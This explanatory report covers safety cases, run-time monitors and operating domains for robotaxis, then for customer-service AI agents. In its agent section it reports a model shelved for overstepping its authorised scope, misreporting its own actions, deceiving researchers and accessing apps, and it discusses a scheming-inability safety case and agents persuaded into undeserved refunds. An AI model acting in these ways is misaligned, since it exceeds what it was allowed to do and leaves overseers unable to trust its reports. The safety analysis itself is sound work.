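| Three networks combined (2025) | 5.2 | 58.1% | 17% | 12 |
| Li and colleagues' method (2026) | 61.3 | 3.3% | 26% | 1.5 |

Average precision rose twelvefold in a year, mainly because the new method produced fewer false alarms. It did not find a larger share of the objects than the single network had. An object counts as found only if the predicted region overlaps the true one by at least half, so some of the "missed" objects may have been detected well enough for a vehicle to brake.

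False alarms remain a problem. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) combines lidar with camera images and reports point counts for STU's validation set. To catch 95 per cent of the 87,499 unexpected points, the system also flagged 20.55 million normal ones, or about 250 for each correct one. A car can ignore isolated points and wait for an object to appear in several scans, but this delays braking and may make the car miss small objects.

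The scores also don't distinguish dangerous errors from harmless ones. In one example from Nekrasov and colleagues, a network confidently labels a chair as a vehicle. The test counts this as a failure, but a car would brake for a vehicle too. Li and colleagues show a worse error, in which a network labels an armchair as road.

These tests provide little evidence about animals. Nekrasov and colleagues name none among their objects. In *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026) criticise STU's scenes as simple, with few unexpected objects. They inserted computer models of objects into real lidar scans, up to 7,268 in one dataset, but placed them all on flat surfaces such as roads and pavements. None was in mid-air, so the tests can't show whether a detector has the weakness that Volvo found.

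SegmentMeIfYouCan, a collection of real photographs, includes animals among its anomalies, but Nekrasov and colleagues list only 110 images in the relevant part. Even if every image showed one animal, the Canberra company's twenty test cars would encounter that many animals in about five weeks.

### Detectors that work from words

Open-vocabulary detectors match parts of an image to written words, so an engineer can add "kangaroo" to the list without collecting pictures of kangaroos, but someone still has to think of adding it. *Open-Vocabulary Domain Generalization in Urban-Scene Segmentation* (2026) reports that adding 150 concepts to 19 standard street classes worked better than specialised detectors of unknown objects. Those concepts came from COCO-Stuff, a labelled image collection whose labels include "zebra" and "giraffe" but not "kangaroo".

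Detectors often have more trouble naming an object than locating it. *OV3D-Bench* (2026) tested seven detectors that estimate objects' 3D positions from a single camera. They located objects well but often chose a related, incorrect label. If a detector calls a kangaroo a deer but places it at the right distance, the car can still avoid it, although it may wrongly predict how the animal will move.

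A detector can also give an object the wrong name with high confidence. *OOVDet* (2026) found that a baseline detector often did this with objects outside its vocabulary, giving them familiar labels. Sykora and colleagues report that open-vocabulary models struggle to outline rare objects even when the prompt contains the correct name. These findings don't necessarily contradict the good result with 150 concepts, because the specialised detectors in that comparison also made many errors.

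A planner may not need an obstacle's name if it has other information about how to treat it. *VOLA* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to predict, for every pixel of a road scene, how suitable the area is to drive on and how serious a collision with it would be. The collision scale ranks empty space lowest, followed by light obstacles, heavy structures and vehicles, with people, cyclists and animals at the top. This would separate a deer from a fallen mattress even if the system had no name for either.

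The model was trained on 3,752 simulated images and then tested on real photographs from SegmentMeIfYouCan. On unexpected objects, its mean recall for the correct collision rank was 69.4 per cent, compared with 57.1 per cent for the best vision-only network and 53.9 per cent for the best vision-language model that relied on prompts alone. Broad knowledge from pictures and text therefore seems to help with unfamiliar objects, but an error rate of about 30 per cent is far too high for the only system that decides whether to brake.

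The two scales also have gaps that matter in Canberra. Animals share the top rank with people, so the planner can't use the rank to distinguish a duck from a child. The labels for where a car can drive are based on the simulator's lanes, traffic lights and objects, so a flooded lane could receive the best rank.

### Monitors that watch the car's own limits

A run-time monitor is supposed to detect situations the car can't handle and trigger the fallback. Some monitors estimate how uncertain the main network is, for example by checking whether several networks disagree. The STU results show that this approach can fail, because networks trained on the same data can all be confidently wrong. Nekrasov and colleagues note that unexpected objects often appear in familiar settings, where the networks readily give them familiar labels.

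Other monitors check whether the car is still inside its ODD, and Popov calls doing this reliably "a serious technical problem". *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes one for a self-parking car. The method starts from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and traces it back to measurable conditions such as fog, rain, light and speed. A Bayesian network, which links these conditions by probabilities, combines them with the uncertainty in the detector and its data. While the car drives, the network estimates how likely the detector is to work and how uncertain that estimate is.

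The monitor also uses rules learned from simulations to decide when the car has left its ODD. Two of the published example rules conflict for a car at 60 km/h in light rain under certain lighting, with one placing it inside the ODD and the other outside. Engineers can find such a conflict by reading the rules, but they can't find a missing condition that way. For example, a nearby kangaroo on a clear evening would not change any of this monitor's measurements.

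Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, estimate a component's failure rate separately for each listed situation, such as rain at night. They use data from the field, including "shadow mode", in which the component runs without controlling the car. With *n* observations of a situation, its remaining uncertainty is

*u* = *W*/(*n* + *W*),

where *W* is the weight of the starting assumption, typically 2 when the outcomes are success and failure. With no observations, *u* is 1, and after 198 it is 0.01. In a trial on detecting people in street images, this method revealed weak conditions and gaps in the data that a single overall failure rate hid.

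If the company lists "large animal at dusk", the method will show that the company has no evidence for that situation. But shadow mode can record a missed kangaroo only if another sensor or a person detects the animal. Otherwise the miss looks the same as an empty road.

### How reliable would detection and monitoring have to be?

Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) studied this with a mathematical model in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*. In the model, a car moves between normal driving, hazards it perceives, hazards it overlooks or perceives late, false alarms and a crash. The researchers defined a hazard as a dangerously small gap between vehicles, and took the frequency and duration of hazards from drone recordings of German motorways. A new hazard began about 18 seconds after the last one ended and lasted about four seconds. They chose the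 crash probabilities themselves, so the results below are not measurements of real cars.

| Assumed failure | Chance of a crash in 9,100 hours, or about a million kilometres |
|---|---|
| The car overlooks 1 hazard in 10,000 | Almost 2% |
| The car overlooks 5 hazards in 10,000 | 8% |
| 1 correctly perceived hazard in a million ends in a crash | Over 80% |
| 2 correctly perceived hazards in a million end in a crash | Almost 100% |

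The paper gives a figure of more than 30 per cent for one overlooked hazard in 1,000, although the first two rows suggest about 15 per cent. When a vehicle perceives correctly but still crashes, the paper attributes the crash to a failure of the safety monitors. Popov concludes that unreliable monitors have the greatest effect on safety.

That conclusion depends heavily on the assumed numbers. The car meets roughly 1.5 million hazards in 9,100 hours, so a one-in-a-million chance of crashing per hazard produces one or two crashes on average. If it overlooks one hazard in 10,000, it overlooks about 150, but the researchers assumed that each had only about a one-in-10,000 chance of ending in a crash. That may be reasonable for motorway traffic, where most small gaps open up again.

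Failing to detect a kangaroo in the lane is more likely to cause a crash. Over a million kilometres, a car in Canberra would meet about 620 large animals at the rate used earlier. If it missed one in 100 and hit half of those it missed, it would have about three crashes. Missed detections could therefore matter far more for local hazards than they do in the motorway model.

False alarms barely affect safety in the model because at most one in 100,000 is assumed to cause a crash. The assumed rate in the earlier Canberra example was one in 1,000. The company would have to measure the actual rate on its own streets before deciding how sensitive its detector should be.

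*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) extends the model to junctions and to slow and fast driving. Perception failures had different effects in these conditions, so even a vehicle with the same miss rate everywhere wouldn't be equally safe everywhere. Popov and colleagues also acknowledge that no safety concept can rule out accidents.

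### Testing the monitor

A monitor has to work on cases that are missing from the data, but engineers need examples of those cases to measure how often it fails. As a partial solution, the company could train its system without a known hazard, such as deer, then check whether the car still stops for deer or the monitor raises an alarm. If the system passed this test with deer, cows and horses in turn, that would be some evidence that it can handle kangaroos, although kangaroos move differently, by hopping.

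Strong statistical evidence would take much longer. By the rule of three, showing that the car overlooks fewer than one kangaroo in 10,000 requires about 30,000 encounters without a miss. The company's test cars meet ninety large animals a month, so reaching that number would take about 28 years. Staged and simulated encounters can be accumulated faster, but they test only what the engineers have thought to include.

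A vehicle could miss fewer obstacles by using two separate systems, a detector and a monitor. If each misses one animal in 100 and their failures are independent, both miss the same animal only once in 10,000 encounters. If they share a camera and the monitor misses half of the animals that the detector misses, both fail once in 200 encounters. This difference is a good reason to pair a camera-based detector with a lidar-based emergency brake.

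The company would still have to show that the two systems fail independently. If the detector misses one animal in 100, the company would have only about three misses on which to test the monitor after 300 encounters, which would take a little over three months.

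## What do standards and regulators require for hazards nobody has listed?

A detector that makes the car stop for anything solid reduces the danger from unlisted hazards, but it doesn't ensure that the company looks for them. Suppose the robotaxi company plans to open in the farming district from the earlier example, where cars meet loose cattle once every 10,000 miles. Many of the roads are unlit, and nobody on the team has thought about cattle. None of the laws discussed below appears to explicitly require a survey of local hazards. Some would probably lead a conscientious company to discover the cattle hazard anyway, and most would expose the problem after a crash or two.

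### Standards that ask for an argument

UL 4600, which supplied the definition of a safety case, requires developers to produce a safety case, have it independently assessed, and respond to long lists of topics that developers tend to forget. They must either address each topic or explain why it doesn't apply. The standard doesn't set a driving test. Responding to the lists takes little effort and is a defence against undescribed hazards, which lie inside the ODD but which no attribute describes. But a team that has tested with dogs and deer could answer a prompt about animals in good faith without considering other species.

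The standard also relies on feedback from the field, through safety performance indicators (SPIs). An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is probably false.

Suppose the company's safety case assumes that cars meet cattle at most once per 10 million miles, as they do in its home cities. Twenty test cars driving 150 miles a day each would cover 10,000 miles in less than four days. If the assumption were true, the chance of any of them meeting cattle in that time would be at most about 1 in 1,000. An SPI that counts encounters could therefore expose the mistake the first time a car meets cattle, while an SPI that counts only collisions couldn't do so until a car hits an animal.

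A hazard that nobody has described has no claim of its own, so it has no SPI. The company needs broader indicators for it, such as hard braking without a recorded cause or objects that the software tracked but couldn't classify. It should report these by district, because a fleet-wide average would hide a few nights of unusual events on farm roads.

ISO 21448 would have the company reduce the area of unknown hazardous scenarios and then argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Exploratory driving would find the cattle if the company did enough of it in the district after dark. But the standard lets the developer choose the routes and the acceptance criterion, and a developer can meet a criterion that averages over the whole ODD without discovering the cattle. The standard also calls for monitoring in operation, so a collision with a cow should at least lead the company to add cattle to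 its list of known hazards.

York's SACE guidance is more specific about how to check a description of the environment. Hawkins and colleagues require the developer to argue that the description includes everything that could affect safe operation and gives each element in enough detail. They also say that developers should consider "non-mission interactions", meaning encounters unrelated to the system's task. For example, an engineer who lists what a taxi service involves will think of kerbs, passengers and other traffic, but may never think of a cow that has pushed through a hedge.

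For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, SACE recommends listing children and adults separately, because treating everyone as "people" can hide differences that affect safety. By the same reasoning, a team would list cattle separately from dogs. SACE also warns that too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse, so the team still has to judge which differences matter. It covers only the work before deployment and leaves the monitoring that would catch a missed hazard to other guidance.

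### The domain on paper and the road outside

HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022) comes closest to requiring a local survey. The British engineering company wrote it with the University of York and two other partners for the UK's Department for Transport. It deals mainly with low-speed automated vehicles and has no legal force.

The report separates the ODD, which records what the designers intended, from a target operating domain (TOD), which records where the vehicle will run. ISO uses a similar term, but HORIBA MIRA adds that the TOD must identify the route or area on a map. An ODD that includes "unlit two-lane rural roads" covers thousands of roads, most of them without cattle. A TOD identifies the lane that runs past a particular dairy farm, so somebody can go there and talk to the farmer.

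Responsibility is divided in the same way. The manufacturer submits a safety case for the vehicle, and the operator submits another for the deployment, in which it must consider hazards specific to the route and explain how it will reduce them. The manufacturer and operator can be the same company. HORIBA MIRA also wants a significant proportion of full-system testing to take place on the deployment route, so it would not let a developer test only in Greenwich and Coventry and then open a service in Milton Keynes.

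This would probably find the cattle before the service opened, though someone who inspects the lane on a weekday afternoon may see only cows behind a fence. It also requires more work for every new area. HORIBA MIRA considered approvals to drive anywhere impracticable for the foreseeable future, and that part of its advice still holds, since robotaxi companies still test locally before opening in each new area.

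HORIBA MIRA wants developers assessing test results to record failures that happened to do no harm, such as failing to detect a pedestrian who never stepped into the vehicle's path. Failing to detect a cow on the verge is the same kind of event, and recording it could reveal the problem before a car hits anything. Once the service opens, data from its vehicles would be used to check the safety case's assumptions. This could expose a wrong assumption about cattle, but only if the company had written that assumption down.

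### European Union

European law has had detailed rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that serve a predefined area or route, as well as automated parking. For robotaxis, it still applies only to small series of up to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted that limit only for automated valet parking.

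Under the 2022 regulation, the manufacturer sets the ODD, and the vehicle must handle every "reasonably foreseeable" critical scenario inside it. Where the regulation's own list of scenarios falls short, the manufacturer must generate more. An appendix shows how, and its example table of moving objects includes animals standing in the lane, entering it or walking along the shoulder. But the next table, which matches events with suitable responses, covers only vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists.

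The physical tests don't include animals either. The minimum set of collision tests uses cars, motorcycles, pedestrians, cyclists and objects such as a dustbin or a fallen bicycle. The approval authority can ask for additional scenarios that fall within the ODD, so an official who knows the district could request a night test with a dummy cow. But an approval from one member state is valid in the others, so the official may work far from the district and not know its hazards.

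The list matters because a hazard can far exceed the regulation's suggested acceptance criterion in one district and still meet it when averaged over the whole fleet. The criterion is one death per 10 million hours of operation. In the farming district, half of all encounters with cattle end in a crash, which means one crash every 20,000 miles, or every 500 hours at an average of 40 mph. If one in 1,000 of these crashes kills somebody, cattle cause a death every 500,000 hours, which is 20 times the suggested rate. But if the district accounts for only 1 per cent of the fleet's hours, cattle add just one death per 50 million hours to the fleet's average, well within the criterion.

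The regulation partly addresses this by also requiring the manufacturer to show, for each safety-relevant scenario, that the automated vehicle is no riskier than a manually driven one. Once cattle are on the list of scenarios, the manufacturer can no longer offset the risk they pose with safe miles in town.

After the service opens, the manufacturer must monitor the fleet, report relevant occurrences and manage new traffic scenarios. The vehicle must record events such as collisions and emergency manoeuvres. Passing within a metre of a cow it never detected doesn't trigger any of the required entries, so the hazard may not be recorded until a vehicle hits a cow.

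The regulation also leaves member states free to regulate traffic and local transport services. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving, for instance, requires a separate approval for each defined operating area. This provides some region-specific evidence and gives a local authority a chance to raise local hazards such as cattle.

### The United Nations regulation and the problem of a new area

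On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that the regulations take effect in January 2027. The forum adopted two parallel texts because some countries approve vehicles before sale and others, including the United States, let manufacturers certify their own.

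The UN rules put even more weight on the safety case than the European ones do. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an entry on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, records the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explaining at the March meeting that the rules depend more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the draft, says that manufacturers must investigate and report safety-relevant occurrences and use what they learn to refine their list of hazards.

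How the rules treat a new area depends partly on a guidance document that the UN groups were still revising in the second half of 2026. In April, WMG, a research group at the University of Warwick, proposed a change to the document's paragraph on safety cases. The existing wording referred to "no new behaviours or traffic flows". The proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), added "dynamic element types", which would presumably make a company check whether the new area has kinds of moving things that the old one lacked. Cattle would count as a new type unless the company had already included them in a broader one, such as "animals".

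GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) contains a later version, from August. Under this version, a company can add an area without changing its ODD if it has considered the conditions and environment there. The company must amend its safety case if the area's traffic laws or traffic behaviour differ from those the system has already been shown to handle.

This has an odd result for local hazards. A move from Phoenix to Canberra would force an amendment because Australians drive on the left, and reviewers might then also notice the hazard from kangaroos. A move from a city to a farming district in the same state changes neither the law nor, in any obvious way, how people drive, so only the word "considered" would give the company a reason to look for cattle. The guidance isn't binding in any case. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records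 a proposal to state that the guidance adds no requirements and that authorities should assess each safety case on its own merits.

### Britain and the United States

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle to drive itself in stated locations and circumstances. The safety principles made under the Act must aim for at least the safety of "careful and competent human drivers". That benchmark could partly replace a survey of local hazards. In the New Forest in southern England, for example, cattle and ponies graze freely beside unlit roads, and a careful driver slows down there at night. An automated car that didn't slow down would fall short of the benchmark, even if it had a good safety record in London.

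The Act also requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and provides for inspectors to investigate incidents. Most of this is not yet in force. In 2025 ministers set a target of the second half of 2027 for bringing it into force. The detailed rules will determine whether an applicant has to supply evidence for each area.

US federal law has no approval stage at which a regulator would check how an automated vehicle responds to cattle. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, none of which includes a test of whether an automated system stops for a cow. NHTSA acts mostly after something has gone wrong, through crash reports and recalls, as it did over the flooded road in San Antonio. The company would usually have to report a collision with a cow, because the damage would exceed $1,000.

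This may change. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* asked for views on the draft UN text and how it might relate to future American rules. In October 2026 the agency sent the UN drafting group a list of possible chapters, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The list includes chapters on safety cases and on obeying the laws of different jurisdictions, but no chapter on the hazards found in different jurisdictions.

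California goes further than the federal government by requiring a state permit to deploy driverless cars. The rules it introduced in 2018 required manufacturers to declare their ODD and certify that the car could not drive itself outside it. Manufacturers also had to name common conditions, such as snow or fog, in which the car could not operate reliably. A company that didn't know about the cattle could have signed the form honestly, while one that did would have had to consider whether that last requirement applied to them.

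The state can also narrow a permit after a failure, as it did in November 2026 when it banned Waymo from freeways. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited an "imminent hazard" (Paoletto and Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). Six days before the ban took effect, three of the cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The following day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

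Both hazards were already listed, since Waymo had recalled its cars over construction zones. The ban shows that a regulator can act within days when a known problem recurs. It provides little evidence about whether the DMV would find a hazard before the first incident.

### What the usual remedies close

A safety case can miss a local hazard in three ways. The company may have listed the hazard without testing for it, never described it, or excluded it from the ODD without giving the car a way to recognise it. The common remedies don't all address the same gap.

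| Remedy | Gap it can close | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Excluding streets or hours | All three, on those streets and at those hours | The same hazard elsewhere or at other times |
| Excluding bad weather | All three, if the warning comes in time | Sudden storms and burst pipes |
| Excluding "cattle on the road" | Lack of tests, on paper | The car has to recognise cattle to know it should stop |
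| Staged opening with safety drivers | Lack of a description, and some of the lack of tests | Hazards that are out of season or very rare |
| Local collision data | Lack of a description | Tests of how the car responds |
| Fences and crossings | None, but encounters become rarer | An open gate |
| Reassessment after a change | Gaps that the change has created | Changes nobody notices |

Narrowing the ODD works best when the company sets limits based on something the car can measure reliably. A car can measure its position and the time, so it can obey a ban on one lane after sunset without having to recognise cows. Avride's closed streets and Tesla's limited hours work this way. Waymo's weather limits are less reliable, because in Atlanta the roads flooded before the official warning. In every case, somebody must already know where the hazard is, so the company can't discover hazards by narrowing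 the ODD.

If cars meet cattle once per 10,000 miles, the twenty test cars in a staged opening would have a 95 per cent chance of an encounter within 30,000 miles, or ten days. But many farmers in colder regions keep cattle indoors over the winter, so a company that began testing in December and carried its first passengers in March could have no incidents on record just before the animals returned to the fields. HORIBA MIRA's operator would learn when the cattle are indoors by asking the farmer.

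Records of past collisions cost less than test driving, but the company has to choose the right ones. A map of wildlife collisions may leave out cattle because they are livestock, so police reports, insurance claims and calls to the council about loose animals would be more useful. Fencing laws also help, because in the open range areas of the American West, owners don't have to fence their cattle off the road. Even a good map only shows where people have hit animals, so it can miss places where animals often stand. If local drivers all slow down at a notorious bend, few collisions may be recorded there, and the company may wrongly assume the bend is safe for cars that don't slow down.

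Fences reduce exposure. A fence that prevents 90 per cent of encounters cuts crashes from one per 20,000 miles to one per 200,000, and it helps human drivers too. The car still has a one-in-two chance of hitting any cow it meets. The company doesn't own the fence, so its safety case now depends on a farmer maintaining it. The company should therefore use a safety performance indicator (SPI) to track encounters in case the fence fails.

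Reassessment closes gaps that open when the company changes its software, operating hours or service area, but it depends on something triggering a review. Moving into a new city will trigger one. A farmer who moves his herd to the other side of the road also changes the risk, but nobody notifies the company.

### Is a redrawn domain a lesson or an escape?

Companies narrow the ODD after a failure because it is quick. Critics object, with good reason, that if a developer removes each road on which its cars fail, no failure can ever count against the claim that the cars are "safe within the ODD".

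The figures can also overstate a developer's progress. Suppose its fleet drives a million miles, 20,000 of them on unlit farm roads, and has one crash with cattle there and one crash elsewhere. If the developer stops driving on the farm roads, its crash rate falls from two per million miles to about one, even though the car is no better at stopping for cattle.

Defenders can reply that a safety case is supposed to change when evidence contradicts it. Passengers are safer if the cars stay off roads they can't handle, and the evidence from the other 980,000 miles is still good. It would be absurd for a company to keep driving among the cattle to protect its original claim. People who lose the service may drive the same dark road themselves, but that is a reason to repair the cars quickly rather than keep sending them out.

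The defenders are right about the road, but the critics' better point concerns how the company finds hazards. The cattle crash showed that the company had missed a hazard a farmer could easily have pointed out, and it may have missed others on the roads still on the map. Redrawing the map doesn't change the company's method. The revised safety case should therefore explain why the company overlooked cattle and what it has done to search for similar omissions. The company should also keep the crash in the published record and state in advance what evidence would justify returning to the road.

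Waymo's freeway service shows why the last condition matters. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company paused freeway rides in May 2026 over construction zones, resumed them later in the year and then had to stop again. Resuming the rides tested Waymo's claim, and the claim failed. This time the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and "other roadway hazards", a category that could cover almost anything. The DMV has set no timetable.

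## Can a general AI agent be given an operating domain?

California could take Waymo's cars off its freeways because a car can check its map to see whether it is on one. An AI agent, which is an AI model that carries out a multi-step task using tools such as a browser or a company's software, has no such map. Its developer can still write an operating domain, but software can enforce only part of it, such as which tools the agent can use and how much money it can pay out. The rest, such as when a customer deserves a refund, exists only as written instructions, which the model may misinterpret or fail to follow.

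### An operating domain for a refund agent

Suppose an American travel company uses an agent built on a general-purpose language model to handle bookings and refunds by phone and text. The company now wants the agent to serve customers in Germany, Japan and South Korea as well, so its engineers draft an operating domain modeled on a driving ODD.

| Part of the domain | What software can enforce | What only words can describe |
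|---|---|---|
| Tools | Search, book, change, cancel, refund, pass the case to a person | Which tool suits the request |
| Permissions | No refund above $300 without a person's approval | When a customer deserves a refund |
| Users | An exact match on name and date of birth before any change | Whether the caller is honest, or is acting for somebody else |
| Data | Only that customer's bookings | Which details matter to the request |
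| Languages | A language detector that passes other languages to a person | Dialect, politeness, two languages in one sentence |
| Laws | Fixed amounts and deadlines for each country | Terms such as "extraordinary circumstances" |
| Tasks | No tools for anything else | What counts as help with a trip |

European law on cancelled flights sets compensation by distance but excuses the airline from paying if "extraordinary circumstances" caused the cancellation. A program can look up the amount, but deciding whether a particular strike or storm qualifies takes judgement.

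The limits in the middle column hold whatever the model does, as long as the software works. A refund tool with a $300 cap rejects a $301 refund even if a customer has persuaded the agent to issue it. But the agent could still pay a thousand undeserved refunds of $299, so the company would also want a daily limit.

The right-hand column is much harder to turn into a domain in the engineering sense. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) treats an ODD as a region in a space of numbers, such as an aircraft's speed and altitude, and constructs that region from recorded data. A monitor can then calculate whether current conditions lie inside it. A program can also turn a customer's message into numbers, but messages with similar numbers may need opposite answers. For example, "I cancelled on Monday" and "I cancelled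 on Tuesday" differ by one word, but only the Monday cancellation may have met the refund deadline.

### Proposed envelopes for agents

Several papers try to give agents something like an ODD. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes ODDs for AI systems in general, and criticizes most audits for examining a system's general properties but not where it will operate. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) separates general-purpose agents, which can edit files, run commands and use the internet, from domain-specific ones, which have a fixed scope and only the tools that scope requires. The refund agent is domain-specific in its tools, although its model is general. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) proposes supplying the model with the facts and manuals of one profession and adding a layer that verifies and approves its actions.

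*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) gives the most detailed version of an operating domain for AI agents. Its "Agent Operational Envelope" has five parts: the actions the agent may take, the subjects it may reason about, the properties that must always hold, the regulations that apply, and a level of autonomy. At the lowest level the agent only makes suggestions, and at the highest it acts alone and reports afterwards. The paper's example agent looks for money laundering at an American financial firm. It may flag a suspicious transaction but may not approve a loan, and it must never tell customers that it has reported them. Software can enforce the ban on approving loans by leaving out the loan tool, but it can't fully enforce the ban on disclosure, because a customer might guess from an evasive answer that they have been reported.

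Tuan and Sanyal would approve an agent that passes at least 95 per cent of its test scenarios, provided the scenarios cover at least 95 per cent of the applicable rules. In their pilot, language models wrote the scenarios using four different methods, and the test suites covered on average only 33 to 48 per cent of a checklist of 125 regulatory requirements. The method with the highest coverage detected 40 per cent of the planted faults, while the other three detected 48 to 57 per cent. This result does not support the idea that suites with better coverage find more faults, though with only 25 faults the ranking may be due to chance.

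The pass mark also applies to an average across all the tests. If the travel company runs 1,000 test conversations, 30 of them in Korean, and the agent fails all 30 but passes the rest, it scores 97 per cent and is approved.

### Does a boundary in words hold?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within its authorised scope and the other whether it correctly reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which summarises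 a Wall Street Journal report, says that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

The model was supposed to be a major advance at working without human help, so a more capable agent is not automatically better at respecting limits. Comparing it with the previous model doesn't show how often either one oversteps, and the travel company would need that rate for its own tasks. Still, the decision shows that tests before release can catch this failure if the developer thinks to look for it.

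The two evaluations also suggest that the company should move whatever it can from the right-hand column of its table to the middle one, because an agent can open an app without permission only if the software lets it. The company should also take its records from the tools rather than from the agent's account, because a model may misreport its actions.

### The deployment that a frontier safety case covers

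OpenAI was deciding about a model that a very large number of people would have used for their own purposes. Researchers began adapting safety cases to such models in 2024. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) asks developers to define the whole system (including the people and software around the models), the setting in which it will operate, and the period for which the argument holds. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) makes scope one of the four components of a safety case. In its illustration, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and the case expires once improvements exceed a stated allowance, such as a year's expected gains from better prompting and supporting software. That scope limits the system and the period, but not the countries, languages or tasks.

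It can leave them open because the illustration relies on what Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument, which claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. If that is true, the setting doesn't matter. The travel company can't argue this way, because an agent that can issue refunds can also issue wrong ones. It has to argue partly from control, meaning the limits in its software, and partly from trustworthiness, meaning that the agent consistently behaves as intended. Clymer and colleagues identify two weak points in trustworthiness arguments, and both can apply to a local hazard: conditions in use may differ from those in the tests, and some inputs are too rare to turn up in testing but common enough to occur in use.

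Later practice has not made the scope much clearer. Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) praises the case for setting out its argument unusually clearly, but the reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its tools, memory and guardrails. The case covered "internal deployment", which could have meant deployment to a few research teams or to all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also asked for the case to state how long it would remain valid, and why, and what behaviour would invalidate it.

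*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises frontier safety cases for concentrating on deployment. In such a case, the developer argues that a system is safe because tests found nothing wrong, whereas an aircraft engine is safe largely because of decisions engineers made while designing it. For the travel company, this means that whoever designs the customer lookup should ask at that stage how Koreans give their names, before anyone tests the finished agent.

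### Names, accents and data formats

For an agent, a local hazard is a rule, custom, language or software quirk that is ordinary in one place and missing from the tests. Name order is the best-documented example. *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, 2026) ran 4,500 simulated phone calls to customer-service agents in six languages. The agents had to find each caller's record before they could help.

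| Language | Calls in which an exact lookup found the customer (GPT and Gemini agents) |
|---|---|
| English | 81–85% |
| Mandarin | 60–74% |
| Korean | 26–56% |

Callers in Korean and Mandarin gave the family name first, as is usual in those languages, and the agents often entered it as the given name. The agents' task completion rate was 18.8 percentage points lower in Korean than in English, and 9.5 points lower in Mandarin. In Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi the difference was not statistically significant, so a company that had tested its agent only in those three languages could easily have concluded that it was ready for Korea. The travel company's draft puts the name check in the column that software enforces. Even if the software enforced the check without error, it would keep out a large share of the Korean customers, because the agent would have entered their names in the wrong order.

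A correction that helps in one country can also do harm in another. When Ray and colleagues stored names in their native script instead of the Latin alphabet, a GPT agent's task completion rose from 37 to 53 per cent in Mandarin but fell from 63 to 37 per cent in Hindi. Each figure comes from only 30 tasks, so the sizes of these changes are uncertain.

Tuan and Sanyal found a similar problem at a Vietnamese bank, where they ran an agent that screened new customers but did not make decisions. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a rule for converting names to plain Latin letters dropped Vietnamese accents. A test suite full of names like Smith and Johnson would not have revealed this fault. Under Vietnamese law, the bank is liable for a missed match even if a vendor's software caused it.

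Some hazards appear only when a particular model is used in a particular language. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) adapts an English test of customer-service agents to Japan, with Japanese names, addresses and prices. The original instructions tell the model to produce output in JSON, a format for exchanging data between programs. In Japanese, this led some models, including Kimi-K3, to send customers raw JSON instead of sentences. That probably explains part of Kimi-K3's fall from 84 per cent on the English retail tasks to 48 per cent on their Japanese versions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher in Japanese on the same tasks, with 85 per cent against 83. A company already operating in a country could therefore introduce a local hazard there by changing its model.

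Translating only the conversation misses much of the problem. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino, and varied which parts of the task were in the local language.

| What was in the local language | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (all in English) | 62% |
| The conversation | 61% |
| The tool descriptions | 55% |
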